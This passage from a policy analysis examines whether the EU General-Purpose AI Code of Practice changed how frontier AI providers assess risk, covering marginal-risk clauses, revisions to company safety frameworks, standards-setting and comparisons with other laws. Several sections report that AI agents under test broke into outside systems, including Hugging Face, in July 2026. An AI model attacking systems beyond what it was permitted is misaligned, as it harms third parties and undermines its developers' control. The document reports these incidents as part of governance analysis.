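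### The Signatory Taskforce

Signatories also discuss the Code's requirements with the AI Office in the Signatory Taskforce. Companies that refused to sign presumably cannot take part, so Meta gave up a chance to influence the interpretation of the Code, which the Commission may well use to judge Meta.

The Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered two questions about risk assessment. *Dispatch from Brussels* (Maiziere, 2026) summarises the AI Office's report for techUK, a British trade association. The Office first explained how providers can study a model's actual use as part of the monitoring they must do after release. It described this evidence as complementing testing before release, not replacing it.

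That position rules out one argument for a lower standard. A provider with hundreds of millions of users might otherwise argue that it can release a model after light testing and learn the rest from its customers. The position also favors such a provider, which has far more usage to study than a small rival and may already run the necessary monitoring. OpenAI, for example, has turned records of ordinary use into a test by replaying its employees' coding tasks.

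Accounts of the meeting differ on how far the Office went. Digital Magazin, a German technology site that dates the report to 3 August, concludes that a provider that tests once and then stops no longer meets the Commission's expectations. Maiziere and CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports only that studying how a model is used can contribute to the assessment. The milder account is more likely to reflect what the Office said, although the Code already requires some monitoring after release.

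### Accepting more risk because a rival does

The second question concerned *marginal-risk clauses*. These let a provider release a model it would otherwise hold back, or release it with weaker safeguards, because a competitor has already put a similarly dangerous model on the market. The provider then assesses how much its model adds to the risk that already exists, rather than how much risk the model poses in total.

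Suppose that the yearly probability of a catastrophic cyberattack is 1%, and that a careless provider releases a model that raises it to 3%. A second provider has a similar model, which would raise the probability to 3.4%. It must wait if it has promised never to release a model that leaves the probability above 2%, but it can go ahead if it has promised only not to add more than half a percentage point. If four more providers follow the second rule and each add 0.4 points, the probability reaches 5%, although none of them has broken its promise.

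A serious argument for the clause is that an attacker who can already use the careless company's model gains little from a second one, so a cautious provider that waits may sacrifice revenue and influence for almost no increase in safety. Waiting might even reduce safety if customers who would have chosen its better-protected model go to the careless company instead. The sum in the example counts against the clause, as does the fact that the least careful company ends up setting the level of risk for everyone. The provider also has to estimate the danger of a rival's model, usually without access to its internal workings or to a version without safeguards, and has an obvious interest in finding that the model is very dangerous.

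Both Maiziere and CADE report that, at the July meeting, the AI Office said it would let providers rely on such a clause only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Maiziere adds that these include safeguards on evidence, and advises techUK's members that these conditions make the clause considerably narrower than people sometimes suggest. Digital Magazin also claims that providers must document which rival model they are comparing themselves with. This would be sensible, but the other two accounts do not mention it, and it may be the magazine's own inference.

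A statement at a meeting carries some weight, though it is not a binding decision, because signatories accept in the Code's ninth recital that they must read the text together with the AI Office's guidance on the Act. Here the Office resisted a lower standard that some companies had written into their own policies.

### How the companies rewrote their Frameworks

OpenAI's clause is in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety policy. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions resemble what the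 AI Office later asked for, though OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them.

Meta's Framework contains a similar idea, but less visibly, in its definition of danger. The test is whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario, so a dangerous model might stay below the threshold if attackers could do the same with someone else's model. Because the definition already includes this comparison, a company that uses it never has to invoke an exception.

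The 2025 revision changed OpenAI's criteria in other ways. Under the first version, from 2023, the company could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The new version allows the release of a model with "High" capabilities if the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. This change is reasonable if the safeguards work, but it replaces a score with a judgement about whether they are sufficient. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under the Framework, saying it would address it through other policies. The Code, by contrast, makes harmful manipulation one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. OpenAI signed it anyway, and so accepted a standard set by others on this point.

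Anthropic made the more dramatic change. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies instead on Risk Reports, in which the company sets out its evidence and reasoning, and on published plans for improving its safeguards.

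The revision lowered Anthropic's criterion for acceptable risk but increased what it must explain. Having to explain more should improve risk assessment, because a company that publishes its reasoning needs better risk models than one that only checks a score against a threshold, and critics can find gaps in that reasoning. But a careful report has much less effect if the company may continue whatever the report's findings. The Code does not allow a signatory to proceed when it finds a risk unacceptable, so in the EU Anthropic could rely on its rivals' progress only by arguing that this progress made the risk acceptable. The AI Office's July statement makes that argument harder to make.

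None of these revisions responded to an enforcement action, since the AI Office had no power to take one. They concern how much risk to accept, for which the Code requires only "appropriate" criteria, and hardly touch evaluation methods, which the Code requires to be state of the art. If companies wanted a less demanding duty, it made sense to change the risk criteria, because a provider that has raised the level of risk it accepts can test its model very well and still release it.

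### Who will write the next standard

The Code is a stopgap until the European standards bodies produce a harmonised standard. Soder and Prović consider that process far too slow for rules that began to apply in August 2025. Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* expects the standards for general-purpose models in August 2027 or later. Because such a standard carries a presumption of conformity, having a method written into it would benefit the method's inventor more than a favourable remark at a Taskforce meeting.

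Companies are well placed to shape AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) found that the European bodies dealing with these standards were heavily skewed towards the technology industry. It cites an Oracle executive who was proud of the software company's place "at the forefront" of AI standardisation. Soder and Prović add that participation fees can keep smaller organisations out. The investigation dates from January 2025, before there was any European standard for systemic-risk models, so it is evidence of who takes part in setting standards but not of what they will decide.

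Providers can also influence what counts as good enough through international standards. Under the Code's fourth recital, signatories may be able to rely on these standards where they cover the same ground. A company could therefore promote its approach in an international committee and later present the resulting standard in Brussels as an independent reference. Industry papers can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. When the members of the Frontier Model Forum agree on how to describe outside assessments, they help define best practice, though not the state of the art.

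The Commission has meanwhile begun to look outside the AI industry for standards of comparison. Its October 2026 study of who should manage risk inside a provider draws on good practice in other safety-critical industries, as well as on the text of the Code. It distinguishes four responsibilities (overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance) and turns them into a detailed checklist. AI companies did not write those practices and cannot agree among themselves to keep the standards low. If the AI Office took the same approach to risk estimation, it could compare a provider's estimate of "very low" risk with nuclear operators' numerical estimates of the probability of a serious accident.

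## Whether the EU Code or something else explains the changes

The third view is that the EU duty has neither sped up nor slowed down providers' risk assessment by much, and that other pressures determine how fast the methods improve. More capable models require new tests, accidents expose gaps, customers ask what could go wrong, employees push for better methods, and other governments make their own demands.

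Much of the history supports the view that something other than the EU Code explains the changes. Developers began publishing their Frameworks voluntarily in 2023, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), two years before the Code appeared. Growing capabilities forced some later changes. METR's tasks, for instance, stopped giving reliable results because the models had become too good at them. An accident led to other changes, including the tests for unauthorised attacks that OpenAI wrote after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

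The influence of customers and staff is harder to see. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies selling mainly to other businesses disclose considerably more about their models than companies selling to consumers, perhaps because business buyers ask more questions. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on responsible AI, which covers fairness and privacy as well as safety. In the earlier studies, this work typically began with individual advocates who improvised with little formal support.

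### What the market would reward without a duty

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled how much companies would spend on safety if they cared only about profit. In the model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that need a chatbot. The provider first decides how much safety training to give the language model. Each agency then negotiates a fee, decides whether to pay for extra safety training, and competes for customers. Only the agencies bear the cost of accidents, for example when the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice. The provider benefits from safety because it can charge more for a safer product.

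The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each wants an advantage over the others. The provider may spend too little, because it receives only part of what its work is worth to the agencies. Suppose more training would cost the provider €6 million and save each of ten agencies €1 million. If the provider could recover only half the savings through higher fees, it would receive €5 million and decide against the training. Together, the agencies could pay the full €6 million and still gain €4 million, but each negotiates alone.

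Tsoy then adds a rule that requires a minimum level of safety investment from the provider. If n₀ is the required level and nₘ is the level the provider would choose anyway, it invests

max(n₀, nₘ).

The rule therefore has no effect on a provider whose customers already make it do more than the law requires. This is the simplest form of the third view. A minimum above nₘ raises investment, but a very strict one may drive the provider out of the market.

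Tsoy's model fits everyday errors better than the risks in the Code, and it explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that gives better advice because bad advice hurts the agency. Most victims of an engineered pandemic would be strangers to both the provider and its customers, so hardly anyone would pay a higher fee to protect them. In the main version of the model, the provider also has no legal liability and no reputation to lose, though Tsoy finds similar results when the provider is liable. Real providers have reputations and compete with one another, which could make them spend more. However, the investment in Tsoy's model is safety training. Customers can notice whether a chatbot behaves well, but they can hardly tell whether anyone has tested it properly for pathogen skills.

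### Other laws and the attacks of July 2026

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, within thirty days of any material change, to publish the new version and a justification (Zhu, 2026, *Silent Revision*).

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, is more likely a response to the California law than to the EU Code. It dates from December 2025, five months after the Code appeared but only weeks before the California law took effect, and its promise to explain changes within thirty days follows that law almost word for word.

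OpenAI wrote a single document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for both the EU and California laws and published it on 28 May 2026. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. These figures follow California's definition of catastrophic risk, and 50 deaths is far below the thousands in OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. The descriptions of cyber and biological risks closely follow the Code. Both laws clearly influenced the document, so it is hard to credit either with any improvement in OpenAI's testing.

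The California law has not visibly made companies more open about changes to their Frameworks. Zhu checked whether readers could learn from the developer's own account of a revision about each material change and whether it strengthened or weakened a commitment. They could not do so for 60% of the changes in revisions completed before 2026, and 67% in those completed afterwards. Zhu draws no conclusion about cause from eight revisions.

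New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq, so it can explain the changes so far only if providers prepared for it early.

The attacks of July 2026 are much more closely connected to particular tests. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models at the end of that month, after the attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By September OpenAI was reporting its tests for unauthorised attacks, and both companies had promised to host embedded evaluators.

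| Period | Possible cause | Changes at about the same time |
|---|---|---|
| July–August 2025 | The Code appears and the EU duty begins | OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models |
| October–December 2025 | California's law approaches | Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, testing tools and compliance framework |
| January–June 2026 | California's law takes effect | Anthropic's Risk Reports; OpenAI's governance framework |
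| July–November 2026 | Models under test attack outside systems; EU fines become possible | Tests for unauthorised attacks; embedded evaluators |

The attacks probably explain the new cyber tests better than any law does, since the tests cover the same behaviour and followed within two months. But an accident can also lead to new tests through the Code's rules on updating Model Reports. OpenAI's governance framework gives a serious incident as an example of what would prompt such an update. A company that rewrote its tests in August 2026 may have been both learning from the accident and meeting its legal duty.

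### Before and after the Code appeared

Risk assessment improved in several ways after July 2025, and the Frameworks began to cover more risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers added sections during 2025 on harmful manipulation, on misalignment (when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend) and on models that copy themselves without human help. The Code requires every signatory to assess harmful manipulation and loss of control, so if the Code had an effect, we would expect additions like these.

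The periods before and after July 2025 are hard to compare because much besides the Code changed. The models became far more capable, which alone would give developers a reason to worry about losing control of them. Some of the work that appeared later had also started earlier. For example, the laboratory trial with novices began two weeks before the final Code.

Companies began learning what the Code would require before July 2025, because they had already seen several drafts. If a provider hired more testers in spring 2025 because of a draft, the comparison would include those testers in the starting point and understate the Code's effect.

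### Signatories and non-signatories

Comparing companies over the same period avoids some of these problems, because they all had access to the same research and faced similar technical change. If the Code had an effect, signatories should have improved more than companies that refused to sign.

Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher than non-signatories on transparency, mostly because of matters such as usage policies, which have little to do with testing for dangerous abilities. The index also scored each company's flagship model as of May 2025, before there was a final Code to sign. Companies that were already open were more likely to sign than to have become open by signing. Scores also varied widely among signatories. IBM received 95 out of 100, the highest score in the index's history, while Mistral was in a bottom group that averaged 15.

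Zhu's study of Frameworks provides a comparison from after the companies decided whether to sign the EU Code. The table gives the number of material changes in five revisions from 2026.

| Company | Signed the safety chapter | Commitments weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | No | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Anthropic | Yes | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 6 | 10 | 11 |
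| Microsoft | Yes | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| xAI | Yes | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Meta, the only one of the five companies that refused to sign the Code, added more commitments than any other company in any revision Zhu traced. Anthropic, which had welcomed the Code, mostly loosened its existing commitments. On this measure, signing the Code was not associated with stronger commitments.

The counts need careful reading, though. A small change of wording counts as much as the removal of Anthropic's pledge to pause, and a change that strengthens a commitment in some ways and weakens it in others counts as a weakening. Anthropic moved some commitments into its compliance framework, where they may still apply. Meta had more room to improve, since SaferAI had rated its earlier Framework well below Anthropic's. Anthropic's Claude models also did much of the coding, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently.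 Most importantly, a company can improve its testing even as it weakens its written commitments.

Meta is also a poor control. It refused the Code, but the AI Act and California's law still apply to it, and it can copy what signatories do. If the Code led signatories to adopt four new tests, and Meta then adopted three of them to satisfy customers or officials, a comparison would attribute only one test to the Code, even though the Code had caused all four.

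The Chinese developers that Brundage and colleagues list among the notable non-signatories are no better as a control. They work under different domestic laws, and several release their models' weights publicly, so a difference between DeepSeek and OpenAI could have many causes besides whether each company signed the Code.

### Before and after enforcement began

Fines became possible on 2 August 2026. A provider that had neglected its duty while it could not be fined should have started to improve around then, and in the following months OpenAI and Anthropic did report new tests and let in outside evaluators. But the attacks on outside systems had happened only weeks earlier, and the AI Office's first formal requests also came after those attacks. The dates alone therefore cannot show whether the companies were responding to the threat of fines or to the attacks.

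Providers had also known the enforcement date since 2024. A sensible company would have prepared early, as OpenAI did when it published its governance framework in May. Deng and colleagues report that in many of the studies they reviewed, companies wrote policies, created specialist posts and set aside money because they expected regulation, before anyone could enforce it. If AI providers did the same, an effective law would produce no sudden change in August 2026.

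There is also little time to compare. A laboratory study with an eight-week trial takes far longer than eight weeks to plan, staff and analyse, so a provider that began one in August because it feared a fine might have nothing to publish before 2027.

### Duties that come only from the Code

Better evidence would come from practices that the Code requires, that providers lacked before, and that other causes would be unlikely to produce. Only a few of the Code's duties meet these conditions, because its drafters built on policies that OpenAI and Anthropic already had. OpenAI's governance framework contains traces of those few.

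Harmful manipulation is the clearest example of the Code's likely influence. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but its May 2026 governance framework includes manipulation as one of four systemic risks. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover manipulation, so the Code is by far the most likely reason for the change. There is little sign yet of new tests, however. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no danger tiers for it, although it sets three for each of the other risks. It also argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand.

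The framework's rules on updating Model Reports also come from the Code. OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and it cites by appendix number the Code's exemption for similarly safe or safer models. It gives further training, riskier uses and serious incidents as examples of reasons to update sooner, but leaves out one of the Code's examples, a material improvement in the state of the art of evaluation methods.

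That omission matters because this clause is the Code's most direct way of making one provider's advance create work for another. OpenAI's examples are not a complete list, so the company has not rejected the duty. It also commits to keeping the framework state-of-the-art, and its yearly review may take account of new best practices. But nothing in the document suggests that OpenAI is preparing to reassess a model because somebody else has invented a better test. If the company worried about this extra work, or hoped to use the clause to raise rivals' costs, one might expect it to give the clause more attention.

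OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm for three of the four risks. But the document gives no probabilities. It expresses the estimates as capability tiers, which describe what a model can do but not how likely harm is.

All this evidence comes from one company's public summary. OpenAI gives the AI Office its full Framework and Model Reports in confidence, and those may contain the missing probabilities and tests, so the comparison may understate what the Code has changed. It could also overstate the effect, because a company's lawyers can add a risk to a document long before its researchers can measure it.

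### What providers say about the Code

OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before enforcement began, says that the company has "strengthened" its approach in line with the EU framework. But most of its safety examples are older than the Code, including testing before release, system cards, a network of outside red-teamers and the Preparedness Framework, which dates from 2023. The main new item is the governance framework. When OpenAI (2026) announced it in May, the company said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and that some of its practices go beyond the law.

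Taken at face value, this supports the third view. OpenAI was already doing most of the work, and the Code led it to describe that work in a new format. Anthropic said when it signed that the Code reflected principles it had long supported, which gives a similar impression. None of these accounts mentions a test that a company runs only because of the Code.

Companies have good reasons to present their testing as voluntary, since doing so earns them credit and makes stricter rules look less necessary. In private they may give the Code more weight, as company representatives did when they spoke to Campos. His account is second-hand, but the companies had no obvious reason to tailor those conversations to a public audience.

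### Whether compliance brings money for testing

The Code could also help safety staff get funding, an effect that outsiders wouldn't notice. More than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies often put other AI development ahead of responsible AI work. Some identify compliance with current or expected law as a "powerful lever" for getting more support. Staff tell their managers that the company must do the work to sell in a regulated market, an argument that succeeds most often in companies with established legal and compliance departments.

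Suppose the head of testing at a provider asks for €3 million for the laboratory study, and the finance department refuses because the company expects to release the model whatever the study finds. Under the Code, the head of testing can reply that the AI Office may ask the company to justify its choice of method, and that exam questions alone will be hard to defend. If the company then pays for the study, outsiders see a better test but may attribute it to the models' growing abilities, and the people involved might not mention the Code either.

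It is uncertain how often this happens in frontier risk teams. Most of the studies concern older kinds of AI, such as systems that score job or loan applications. Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind because working conditions there may differ. Most of the evidence comes from interviews in which staff describe what persuaded their managers, and only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, which has signed the Code.

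The effect may be smaller at the leading AI companies, where senior managers already take an interest in dangerous-capability tests because the results can delay a flagship model. After the attacks of July 2026, a head of cyber testing probably did not need the AI Act to get their attention. The Act should matter more for work that the business could easily do without, such as estimating the probability of harm or measuring how well a model manipulates people.

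Legal pressure can also lead to what Deng and colleagues call "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and writes documents that satisfy the regulator but leave its decisions unchanged. OpenAI's section on manipulation could be the start of a research programme, or it could have been written only to satisfy the AI Office. The company has promised to review the governance framework at least once a year. If a later version contains measurable tiers for manipulation and the next system cards report tests against them, there will be a good case that the Code caused the research.
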